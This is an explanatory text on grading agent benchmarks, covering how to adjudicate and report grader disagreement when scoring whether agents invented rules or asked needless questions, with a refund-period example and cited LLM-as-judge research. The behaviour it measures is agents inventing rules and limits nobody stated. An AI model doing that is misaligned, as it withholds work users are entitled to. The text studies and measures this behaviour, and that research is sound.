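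Adjudication means having someone resolve the cases on which graders disagree. To validate HiL-Bench's simulated client, two annotators labeled each question independently and a third settled their disputes. This works well when one grader overlooked something, such as a sentence in the agent's message, but less well when both readings are defensible, because the third vote makes a disputed label look certain. Adjudicators should therefore be able to answer "unresolved". They also shouldn't know which agent wrote the code.

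The simplest way to handle unresolved items is to report them separately. Suppose two graders agree that 44 of 100 runs contain an invented rule and that 44 don't, but disagree about the other 12. The invention rate is between 44% and 56%, depending on how the disputes are settled, before counting sampling error. If another agent's range is 60% to 65%, the disputes can't change which agent did better in the test. Separate reporting doesn't catch errors that both graders share, so people who know the domain still need to check the grades.

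### When disagreement means the rule was open

Some disagreement is error, as when a grader misses the line in the help page that states the refund period. But if two careful graders disagree about what the request specifies, the request may be unclear. Treating all disagreement as noise would discard some of the best evidence that the request leaves a rule unspecified.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three causes of disagreement: graders interpret an item differently, make mistakes, or have to pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. They suggest letting graders select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option. In their test on toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual method, which validates judges against a single correct label, performed 34% worse than the one selected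 by their approach.

A benchmark can separate these causes in the refund task by asking each grader to cite the text or convention that settles the period, then asking again later without showing the first answer. If a grader can't find a source or changes their mind, the first label was probably a mistake. If both graders stand by different readings and can defend them, the wording probably allows both. For language-model judges, rerunning the same prompt gives a rough estimate of the noise. When Aggarwal and Hu did this, the pair's flag changed on 6 of 138 tasks.

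The fairest treatment of disputed rules is to leave them out of both the invention rate and the needless-flag rate until somebody rewrites the task. Graders may disagree because one of them doesn't know the field, and counting the rule as open would then penalize an agent that correctly followed a convention. Counting disputed rules as settled would penalize an agent for asking a sensible question. For the refund period, the task author could add a sentence that states the limit, or remove the clue that made one grader think the request already had one.
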